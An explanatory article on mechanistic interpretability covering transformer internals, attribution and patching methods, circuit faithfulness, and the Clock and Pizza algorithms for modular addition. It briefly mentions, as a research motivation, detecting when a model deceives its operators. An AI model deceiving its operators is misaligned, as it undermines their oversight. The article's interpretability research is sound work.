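# Reverse-engineering the algorithms neural networks learn, and the obstacle of many mechanisms

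## What mechanistic interpretability aims at, and the tools it uses

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the function's outputs fit the training data, and nobody writes down the steps by which the network gets from input to output. Researchers try to work out those steps by studying the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network produces on a particular input. They hope to end up with an algorithm that a person can read.

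Most of this work now concerns language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models are convenient to study because a researcher with access to one can record and change any of its intermediate numbers, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But even on simple tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming the city where a landmark stands, researchers keep finding several overlapping mechanisms where they might have hoped for one. How much that matters depends on the field's goals and on what its tools can detect.

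### Source code from a compiled program

Mechanistic interpretability is usually compared to reverse-engineering software. A compiler turns a programmer's readable source code into a binary, a long sequence of machine instructions without the variable names or comments. Reverse engineers start from the binary and work back towards something readable. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes its work on transformers, the type of network underlying most current language models, as this kind of reverse engineering. In a 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the network's weights to the binary, its architecture to the machine that runs the binary, its activations to the program's memory, and a single unit, or a direction in the space of activations, to a variable.

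Olah took the comparison seriously because the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody can understand a network by going through what it does on each input. The same is true of an operating system, yet engineers can understand operating systems because the code describes the behaviour far more briefly than a table of inputs and outputs could. A network's weights are also a finite description, though people may not be able to follow it. Olah expected understanding the weights to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program.

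Unlike compiled software, a neural network never had source code. Training goes straight from an objective to a set of weights, as the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* points out. Researchers are therefore betting that a readable version of the network is possible, without the assurance that a readable original once existed. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) described this bet as the field's core hypothesis: models learn algorithms that humans can comprehend, because such structure helps them predict text, but nothing in training rewards them for making it legible. The hypothesis has held at least once, in a very small network trained on modular addition, but the general claim is hard to test. When an audience member asked how one might falsify it, Nanda reasonably replied that a failed attempt leaves open whether the network is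 uninterpretable or the interpreter lacks skill, so the hypothesis has to be supported case by case.

### What would count as success

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have different goals. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) set the most ambitious one, a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode (program steps written out for human readers). Some researchers have the narrower goal of explaining how a model produces a single behaviour, such as how the small model GPT-2 ends a sentence like "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to" with "Mary" and not "John". Others start from a practical need, such as detecting when a model is deceiving its operators, and use whatever knowledge of the model's internals helps them meet it.

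A full reconstruction of a behaviour would describe every mechanism behind it in human-readable terms, so that a reader could predict the model's output from the description alone. Nanda expected that anyone who wants to explain 99.9% of a model's performance will face a long tail of miscellaneous heuristics, while someone who wants only the broad outlines of why a model gave one answer and not another can often find something to reason about. Nanda also doubted that interpretability would ever provide guarantees as strong as a formal proof.

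Researchers now openly disagree about these goals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes one camp that works on steering and monitoring models without waiting for complete understanding, and another that holds out for a complete causal account even if that takes a great deal of effort and resources. The goals can fail independently. A deception detector could still work even if nobody could ever write the pseudocode of a language model, and its success would not be evidence that the pseudocode can be written.

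The meaning of the term "mechanistic interpretability" has changed over time. Olah coined it, and it first appeared publicly in 2020, in a series of articles on image-recognition networks. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, it was meant to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a network's output and which were then attracting much scepticism. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current uses. The narrow technical sense covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, and the broad technical sense covers any research that describes a network's internals. The other two senses are cultural: one refers to work by a particular community, many of whose members came from AI safety, and the other has expanded to include all interpretability research. Researchers with a linguistic focus had been studying the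 internals of language models since about 2016, often with similar methods, but their work was not always called mechanistic.

Saphra and Wiegreffe report proposals to narrow the technical sense further by reserving the term for complete causal pathways from input to output, which would exclude most of the field's early results. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise calls for end-to-end explanations that evidence could refute. Barez and colleagues require only that the analysis deal with the model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. By that standard, decoding a fact from a model's activations is not yet a mechanistic result, because the model may not use that information.

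### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, numerals or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In Llama3-8B, the main model studied in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is one token, so the prompt "226 - 68 =" is four tokens. From the tokens so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token $t$ is $e^{\text{logit}_t}$ divided by the sum of the same expression over the whole vocabulary.

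All this happens in one pass through the network. To produce longer text, the model appends a token and runs again. Most circuit research studies a single pass, and Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many tokens among the things current methods handle poorly.

At each token position the model maintains a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This is the residual stream. It begins as the embedding, a learned vector that represents the token at that position. Each layer then takes the current vector as its input and adds its own output to it. Two kinds of part do the adding:

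- Attention heads carry information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones and copies over a weighted mixture of what it finds there. In "The Colosseum is in", a head at the final position might put most of its weight on "Colosseum" and bring forward information about the building.
- MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") transform each position separately. Such a layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number from the residual stream, its activation, and adds a fixed vector of its own in proportion to that number.

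The final residual stream is therefore a plain sum. Write $x_0$ for the embedding, $a_j$ for the output of attention head $j$ and $m_k$ for the output of MLP layer $k$, all at the last position. Then

$$x = x_0 + \sum_j a_j + \sum_k m_k .$$

To get the logit of token $t$, the model takes the dot product of $x$ with a vector $u_t$ that belongs to that token, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

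$$\text{logit}_t = u_t \cdot x_0 + \sum_j u_t \cdot a_j + \sum_k u_t \cdot m_k .$$

Every term on the right belongs to exactly one part of the model. An MLP layer's term can be split further, because the layer's output is a sum over its neurons (plus a constant). A neuron with activation $n$ and output vector $v$ contributes $n\,(u_t \cdot v)$ to the logit. Before each layer, and again before the logits, the model rescales the residual stream, a step called layer normalisation. The rescaling depends on the whole vector, so the sum is exact only if the analyst holds the scale fixed at its value in the run under study, as researchers routinely do.

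### Features, superposition and circuits

The sum runs over heads, layers and neurons because engineers built the network from those parts, but the learned algorithm may not make sense when divided that way. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being Python code or the current token being the last one in "Eiffel Tower". The working assumption is that a feature usually corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that its strength is how far the activations extend along that direction.

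Many neurons respond to more than one feature, so a network does not resemble a program in which every memory location holds one variable. Nanda mentions a neuron that responds to both poetry and card games. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but Bereska and Gavves note that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Overlap causes interference between features. However, most features are absent from most inputs, so two overlapping features are seldom active together, and a network can gain more from the extra features than it loses to interference.

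This remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point to theoretical work in which neurons acquire several unrelated meanings even though there are no more features than neurons, so such neurons alone do not prove superposition. Under either explanation, the reverse engineer faces much the same problem of first having to decide where one variable ends and the next begins. Olah thought that success depended on this step more than on any other.

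A mechanism is a set of model parts and the causal steps by which they turn certain inputs into a contribution to the output. A circuit is a subset of the model's parts, with their connections, that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Because a circuit is a claim about which parts are involved, it can contain several mechanisms.

### Three measurements on one prompt

For example, a competent model continues the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The quickest measurement is direct logit attribution, which means reading off the terms of the sum above. The numbers in this table are invented.

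| Part | Adds to "Rome" | Adds to "Paris" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One attention head | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| One later MLP layer | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Everything else | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Total logit | 14 | 9 | 5 |

The last column, the difference between the two logits, matters most. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a logit means little in isolation, but the difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. Taking the difference also cancels anything that raises both cities' logits equally, such as the expectation that a place name comes next. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends using this difference to measure the results of experiments, partly because it can reveal parts of the network that make the right answer less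 likely.

Working with logits has a further advantage when many parts contribute. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes a hypothetical model where the right answer has a logit of 100, the runner-up has 0, and a hundred parts supply one unit each. Removing any one part lowers the right answer's logit by one unit but barely moves its probability from 1. An analyst who tested the parts one at a time and looked only at probabilities would conclude that none of them mattered.

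Direct logit attribution measures only what a part adds directly to the output, so a head that matters because a later layer depends on its result may score zero. Ablation also detects these indirect effects. The researcher removes the part's contribution, runs the rest of the network, and checks what changes. Suppose the MLP layer in the table takes some of its input from the attention head. Setting the head's output to zero then removes the 4 units it added directly and perhaps 1 of the MLP layer's 2, so the difference between "Rome" and "Paris" falls from 5 to 0.

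However, zero is an arbitrary replacement. Nanda observes that if an activation always lies between 100 and 102, later layers may rely on it as a constant, and zeroing it can ruin the model's performance on every task. Many researchers therefore substitute the part's average activation over a set of prompts. This is better, but the average can still be a value the model never produces, such as the centre of a circle on which the activations lie.

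Either way, ablation destroys everything the part was carrying. Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with this same prompt. The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites one part's activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that part carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Repeating this for every layer or head maps where this information travels. The two prompts share the same language, grammar and type of answer, so the map leaves out parts that deal only with those. A different pair of prompts gives a different map. For example, patching from an Italian version of the sentence would locate the parts that represent the language.

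The direction of the patch also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda call it noising when the researcher inserts activations from the altered prompt into the original run, which tests whether a part is necessary. Denoising inserts original activations into the altered run and tests whether a part is sufficient. Suppose that either of two parts, A or B, is enough to produce the answer. Noising one alone changes nothing because the other still works, but denoising either one restores the answer, so denoising finds both. If the answer instead requires A and B together, noising either one disrupts it, while denoising them one at a time finds neither. Ablation resembles noising in this respect, so an experimenter who removes parts one at a time can miss mechanisms that duplicate one another.

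### Scoring a circuit

These measurements yield a list of important parts. To test whether the list amounts to a circuit, researchers keep the listed parts, ablate all the others, and ask how much of the model's performance remains. That share is the circuit's faithfulness. Definitions vary in detail; Nikankin and colleagues use

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)} .$$

Here $c$ is the circuit, $M$ is the whole model, and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit, the model with every part ablated. The normalised logit, $NL$, is the logit of the correct answer divided by the largest logit of any token. To compute $NL(c)$, the researchers replace the activation of every part outside the circuit with its average over all their arithmetic prompts. They test only on prompts that the whole model answers correctly, where the correct answer has the largest logit, so $NL(M)$ is always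 1.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Let the intact model give the correct answer a logit of 20, the highest of all, so that $NL(M) = 20/20 = 1$. With everything ablated, the correct answer gets 6 and some other token leads with 15, so $NL(\emptyset) = 6/15 = 0.4$. With only the circuit running normally, the correct answer gets 18 and the leading token 20, so $NL(c) = 0.9$. Then

$$F(c) = \frac{0.9 - 0.4}{1 - 0.4} \approx 0.83 .$$

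Subtracting 0.4 from both the numerator and the denominator ensures that the circuit isn't credited with what the model achieves without any computation specific to the prompt.

The reduced model in this example scores 0.83 but still gets the answer wrong, because another token has a logit of 20 and the correct one has 18. The score is therefore not the percentage of answers the model gets right. Nikankin and colleagues call the normalised logit a proxy for accuracy, which is reasonable as long as one remembers the difference. Their circuit for Llama3-8B averages 0.96 over the four arithmetic operations, but that average alone does not determine how often the circuit would give the right answer.

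A high score shows that, on the tested prompts, the model still ranks the correct answer at or near the top when the parts outside the circuit stop responding to the particular numbers in the question. Those parts may still supply whatever all the prompts have in common, because averages over arithmetic prompts preserve it. For example, ablation would leave the output of an MLP layer that always signals "a number comes next" nearly unchanged, so the layer would never appear in the circuit.

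The score applies only to the tested prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching experiments support no conclusions about inputs outside the distribution the researcher chose. They also warn that "circuit" in this literature usually means a set of parts that is sufficient but not necessarily the smallest, although Nikankin and colleagues define it as a minimal subset. A large circuit can score well simply because it leaves little out, and the whole model scores exactly 1 without explaining anything. A high score for one circuit also doesn't rule out a different circuit that does equally well.

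Barez and colleagues warn that an analyst who has found a causal pathway may still be unable to tell whether it suffices for the behaviour or is one of several mechanisms that produce it jointly. Measuring faithfulness can show whether a given set of parts suffices on a given set of prompts, but not how many mechanisms the set contains. A circuit with a faithfulness score of 0.96 might implement a single algorithm, or hundreds of small rules whose contributions add up to the right answer.

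## A complete case: modular addition in a small transformer

Modular addition wraps around, like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and the answer is the remainder after dividing the ordinary sum by 113. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task and worked out from the weights how they solve it. Other researchers still use these networks as a standard example of a model whose algorithm is known.

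The main network has one layer with four attention heads, a 128-dimensional residual stream and an MLP of 512 neurons. Its input is three tokens, $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and it produces its answer at the equals sign. Each number is a separate token, so at the start of training the network has no information about which numbers are neighbours.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It quickly memorised the training questions but failed on the others. Its accuracy on unseen questions climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed improvement is known as grokking. Memorised answers don't help with unseen questions, so by then the network had to contain some general method.

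### Addition as rotation

The method places the numbers around a circle. At frequency $k$, each step from one number to the next covers $k/113$ of a full turn, so the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles.

For $k = 14$, the number 50 sits at 700/113 turns, which is six full turns and 22/113 of another. The number 80 sits at 1120/113 turns, or nine full turns and 103/113. Full turns don't change a position on the circle, so the sum is 22/113 + 103/113 = 125/113, or one full turn and 12/113. The number 17 sits at 238/113 turns, which also leaves 12/113. Adding positions on the circle therefore wraps the sum automatically, which addition on a number line does not do.

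The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, the two coordinates of a point on the circle. It proceeds in four steps:

1. The embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$ for a handful of frequencies.
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine these into the coordinates of the sum, using an identity from school trigonometry: the cosine of the sum of two angles is the product of their cosines minus the product of their sines. A similar identity gives the sine. For 50 and 80 at frequency 14, the cosine is 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) ≈ 0.786, which is the cosine of 12/113 of a turn.
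3. The output weights compare the result with every candidate answer $c$ by computing $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer and is smaller for every other $c$.
4. The network adds up these scores over its frequencies.

The logit of $c$ is therefore approximately

$$\text{logit}_c \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\},$$

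where the $\alpha_k$ are positive weights that the network learned. Another network with a different random start learns different frequencies.

The right answer already has the highest score at each individual frequency, so the fourth step may look unnecessary. The table shows the scores for 50 + 80, with every weight $\alpha_k$ set to 1 for simplicity.

| Candidate $c$ | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Sum |
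|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

At frequency 14, the logit for the correct answer is only 0.002 higher than the logit for 25. Eight steps of 14/113 make 112/113 of a turn, so numbers eight apart land at almost the same point on the circle. The network would have to multiply its logits by thousands to turn so small a difference into near certainty, but its training penalised large weights.

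Frequency 35 puts 25 on the opposite side of the circle from 17, reducing 25's two-frequency total to 0.008. But 33 scores high at both frequencies, for a total of 1.956 out of a possible 2. Adding frequency 52 lowers 33's total to 1.305 out of 3. With all five frequencies, the strongest of the 112 wrong answers are 33 and 1, both 16 away from 17. Each scores 2.59, compared with 5 for the right answer. Nanda and colleagues explain that the network adds several waves because they all peak together at the right answer and partly cancel everywhere else.

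### The evidence and its gaps

The first evidence came from the weights. A Fourier transform splits a pattern into waves and measures the strength of each. The embedding had appreciable strength at only six of the 56 distinct frequencies possible over 113 numbers, and five of those six mattered later in the network. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the weights from the neurons to the logits with an error below 0.55% of their overall size. The cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$, which the second step requires, explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations along these directions.

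They then tested the account by ablation, measuring the effect on the network's loss, the penalty that training minimises. A loss of zero means complete confidence in the right answer, and giving all 113 numbers equal probability produces a loss of about 4.7. The intact network's loss was 0.00000024. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP layer's output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

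The sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits, and when the researchers substituted it for the real logits, the loss fell to about a fifth of what it had been. A person with the formula and five fitted weights can therefore predict the network's answers without running it. The formulas cover the individual neurons less completely. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. The other 79 neurons fitted less well, and the researchers left them unchanged. Four more networks trained from different random starts learned the same method, with three or four frequencies each.

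The account also explained the network's sudden improvement during training. By tracking the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the network built most of the rotation method between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while its performance on unseen questions hardly changed. That performance improved suddenly afterwards, as the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

The paper describes the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object that the paper identifies the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. The objection is fair. The reconstruction was very nearly complete, but it had this gap at the network's only MLP layer.

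### Stricter tests of a claimed algorithm

Ablation shows that a part matters, but a hypothesis about the algorithm is more specific, including about which inputs each part should treat alike. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests these details. The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the network. The procedure then replaces each part's activation with its activation on another input, chosen at random from those for which the matching step gives the same result. For parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis, the replacement can come from any input. The procedure makes as many of these swaps at once as the hypothesis allows, and performance should not suffer if the hypothesis is right.

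Suppose someone claims that the neurons of each frequency carry information only about the sum $a+b$. To test this, a researcher could run the network on 50 + 80 but replace the activations of the frequency-14 neurons with those from 100 + 30, and the activations of the frequency-35 neurons with those from 5 + 12. All three sums equal 17 modulo 113, so the network should still output 17 with its usual confidence. If it does worse, the neurons must carry something besides the sum.

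Redwood Research prefers these swaps to zeroing or averaging because a borrowed activation is one the network actually produces. A swap removes only the link between the activation and the current input, which shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is right. The test still cannot rule out every wrong hypothesis, because it checks whether the network treats the right inputs as interchangeable, and a part could pass while representing the result in a form the hypothesis does not describe.

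*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter criterion than unchanged performance. An algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. The standard experiment is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with the algorithm used to predict the new output. For example, a researcher might run the network on 50 + 80 but insert the representation of the first number from a run on 60 + 5. With the same substitution, the algorithm computes 60 + 80 = 140, which is 27 modulo 113, so the network should also output 27. The share of interventions in which the two agree measures how well the algorithm approximates the network.

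An analyst still has to propose the algorithm and decide which part of the network matches which variable. As Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out, an analyst who tests the wrong matches may miss a structure that exists.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the rotation method the "Clock" in *The Clock and the Pizza*, and found that a small change in the architecture produced a different method. They trained networks to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, which can multiply information about one number by information about the other, as the Clock's trigonometric identities require. In others, the researchers fixed the attention weights, so the heads could only add the two embeddings. Both kinds learned to answer every question correctly, and both could place the numbers on circles.

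The networks with fixed attention used what the paper calls the Pizza algorithm, which works with the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum by identifying the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza. The algorithm requires no multiplication. It needs something like an absolute value to treat the two ends of a line alike, which MLP neurons can easily compute.

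But 11 and 5 also add up to 4, and they sit opposite each other. Their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross, so it gives no information about the sum. The same weakness appears in the formula for the logits at one frequency (with 59 in place of 113 in $w_k$):

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

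The extra factor depends on the difference between the two inputs and shrinks to zero when they are opposite each other. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network's embedding to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed at particular values of $a-b$. With three circles it reached 91.4%. The embedding had three more circles, each with twice the frequency of one of the first three. Doubling the frequency brings opposite numbers together, so these circles work best for the pairs that the others handle worst. With all six, the network answered everything correctly. Zhong and colleagues describe the circles as several imperfect copies of one algorithm that run in parallel and correct one another's errors.

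They also varied the attention gradually between fixed and ordinary attention, and found a fairly sharp transition from Pizza to Clock. Networks near the transition had intermediate properties. Such a network could use some of its circles for the Clock and others for the Pizza, but the paper offers this only as a possibility and doesn't reverse-engineer one of these networks.

In the same study, only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Among networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those networks for later study. This less famous result matters more for anyone hoping to explain every network trained on this task.

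Yip and colleagues took on the remaining gap, the MLP layer, in the Pizza networks. They found that the layer approximates an integral, the area under a curve:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

Each neuron applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron also has its own value of the angle $\phi$ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area. With enough neurons spread around the circle, the rectangles add up to nearly the exact integral. In the network they studied most closely, the error was 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. Without checking every input, they could guarantee only a loose limit on the error, between 48% and 70%. The gap between the actual error and this limit gives some idea of how much about the layer remained unexplained.

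The Clock formula fitted the final logits of this Pizza network better than the Pizza formula did, explaining 98% of the variance against 86%, so an analyst who looked only at the output would have named the wrong algorithm. Each neuron also responded weakly to double its main frequency, and these small responses made up for the Pizza's weakness with opposite numbers.

### One algorithm or several?

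McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same strategy. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, a number between 0 and 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each remainder alone leaves several possibilities, but only 10 is on both lists.

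The theorem needs a modulus that splits into factors, such as 91 = 7 × 13, but 113 is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version of the theorem. In the table above, frequency 14 gives almost the same score to 17, 25 and 33, and by symmetry to 9 and 1. The researchers call these numbers an approximate coset, meaning a set whose members score nearly the same at one frequency. Other frequencies group the numbers differently, and only the right answer is in the highest-scoring group for every frequency.

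This account makes a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose one draws $m$ frequencies at random for addition modulo $n$ and gives them equal weight. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every rival by more than $\delta m$ as long as

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For $n = 113$, $\rho = 1/2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 3.9. Four random frequencies therefore give a lead of more than 0.4 at least half the time, and six are enough for a modulus ten times larger. The number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found the same growth in trained networks over a wide range of moduli. They also replaced neurons with fitted waves in transformers and plain MLPs of one to four layers, and the networks usually remained accurate.

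That is good evidence for a shared strategy, but the strategy does not specify how a network computes each clue, and this is where Zhong and colleagues found the difference. Two networks can follow the same strategy and still need separate explanations of their heads and neurons, just as two programs can implement one algorithm with different code. Whether the networks contain one algorithm or several therefore depends partly on how detailed the explanation has to be.

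*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later study by much of the same team, disputes that Clock and Pizza networks differ even in the details. It compared 703 trained networks by looking at all the neurons of one frequency together. In the supposed Clock networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the filled disc expected of a Pizza. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of their variation, even in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The team concludes that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training. If that is right, Nanda and colleagues' formula still predicts the network's answers, but part of the accepted explanation of how the network reaches them needs correcting. The correction came almost three years after the original paper, although the network has only one layer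 and performs only one task.

### What made the case tractable

The researchers knew to look for waves because they knew exactly what function the network had to compute, and mathematicians had long understood it. Such knowledge also mattered for networks that *multiply* modulo a prime. Earlier work had found strength at all frequencies in these networks, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced this pattern to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. Every non-zero number modulo 113 is a power of some fixed number, so one can multiply by adding exponents. With a transform based on the exponents, the embedding became sparse and the network turned out to be doing addition again. If nobody had known about that relationship, the same weights might still seem uninterpretable.

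There are only 12,769 possible questions, so the researchers also computed each neuron's activation on every one and checked their formulas against the complete table. This left no untested question on which the network might behave differently.

The network had fewer than a quarter of a million weights and had learned only addition. Researchers could sort most of its neurons by frequency because no other task used them. Small size alone does not make a network understandable, since researchers have been unable to understand some even smaller models.

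Later work has extended the case slightly. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on questions such as "b = 17, b + 19", modulo 59. One mechanism looked up the value of each variable and passed it to an addition circuit built on the familiar waves. The network used the same circuit when the question contained plain numbers, and the circuit alone answered 99.94% of those questions correctly. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained networks to do arithmetic modulo 113 in two artificial languages. Removing the wave directions cut accuracy by at least 96 percentage points in every network. Related trigonometric representations appear in large language models, but they share the network with everything else the model has learned. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a great deal of manual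 work for a task solved by a single circuit, and that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks.

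## What it means for a model to use several mechanisms at once

Researchers used one formula to describe most of a network trained only on modular addition, but in language models they usually report several mechanisms for the same task. "Several mechanisms" can mean at least five different things, some of which make a model much harder to explain than others.

Suppose a model answers "Rome" to the Colosseum prompt, and A and B are two sets of its parts. The table uses invented figures to show how many logits each set adds to Rome's lead over the runner-up.

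| Situation | Intact model | With A removed |
|---|---|---|
| Different mechanisms for different inputs | A adds 5 on some prompts, B adds 5 on the others | The lead falls to 0 on A's prompts and stays at 5 on B's |
| Additive mechanisms | A adds 3 and B adds 2 | The lead falls from 5 to 2 |
| Backup mechanism | A adds 5 and B adds nothing | B now adds 4, so the lead falls only to 4 |
| Competing mechanisms | A adds 5 and B subtracts 3 | The lead of 2 becomes a deficit of 3 |
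| One mechanism spread over many parts | A and B are two of ten similar neurons that add 0.5 each | The lead falls from 5 to 4.5 |

The backup in the third row is a form of self-repair, and it makes A look less important in a removal experiment than it is in the intact model. The last row describes distribution, which differs from having many mechanisms. In the Pizza networks, for example, one formula described a whole layer of neurons.

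All five situations concern what happens inside a model, which is separate from whether several explanations fit it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) treats every algorithm that could solve a task as a hypothesis, and two of these hypotheses might both pass a test on a network that contains only one mechanism.

### Different inputs, different mechanisms

A person might add 99 to a number by adding 100 and subtracting 1, but work out 47 + 36 column by column. A model could likewise use one mechanism for some questions and another for the rest.

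Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, looked for multiple mechanisms in GPT-2 small after training it further on two toy tasks until it made no mistakes. One task was to evaluate 64 logical formulas, such as "not (true and not false)". They proposed several hypotheses about what the residual stream stores after layer 10, for example the first truth value before its own "not" is applied, or that value afterwards. They tested each hypothesis with interchange interventions on pairs of formulas and looked for a large set of formulas on which the hypothesis never failed.

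When some formulas were assigned to one hypothesis and some to another, one pair of hypotheses covered 75% of the formulas without a failure, and another pair covered 88%. No hypothesis in either pair covered more than half by itself.

Layer 10 therefore seems to represent different things for different formulas, but this need not mean that the model uses different algorithms. If it applies the "not" by that layer in some formulas and later in others, it may be following the same steps at different speeds. Adding a second hypothesis can also hardly reduce the coverage, so we would expect some improvement in either case.

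### Additive mechanisms

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how language models recall facts and concluded that they do it additively. They call a computation additive if it meets three conditions:

1. Several parts of the model directly and independently raise the logit of the correct answer, relative to the average logit.
2. These parts are qualitatively different, meaning that their effects across the possible answers differ in a meaningful way.
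3. Their contributions reinforce one another on the correct answer, even if some of the parts would favour a different answer when taken alone.

The requirement that the parts differ excludes a model that merely contains two identical parts and becomes more confident as a result.

An example is a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit of "true" if the number is divisible by 2, and another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. A constant bias adds −1.5 to the same logit. The logit of "false" stays at 0, so the model answers "true" whenever the logit of "true" is positive.

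| Number | Divisible by 2 | Divisible by 3 | Bias | Logit of "true" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | +1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | true |
| 8 | +1 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | false |
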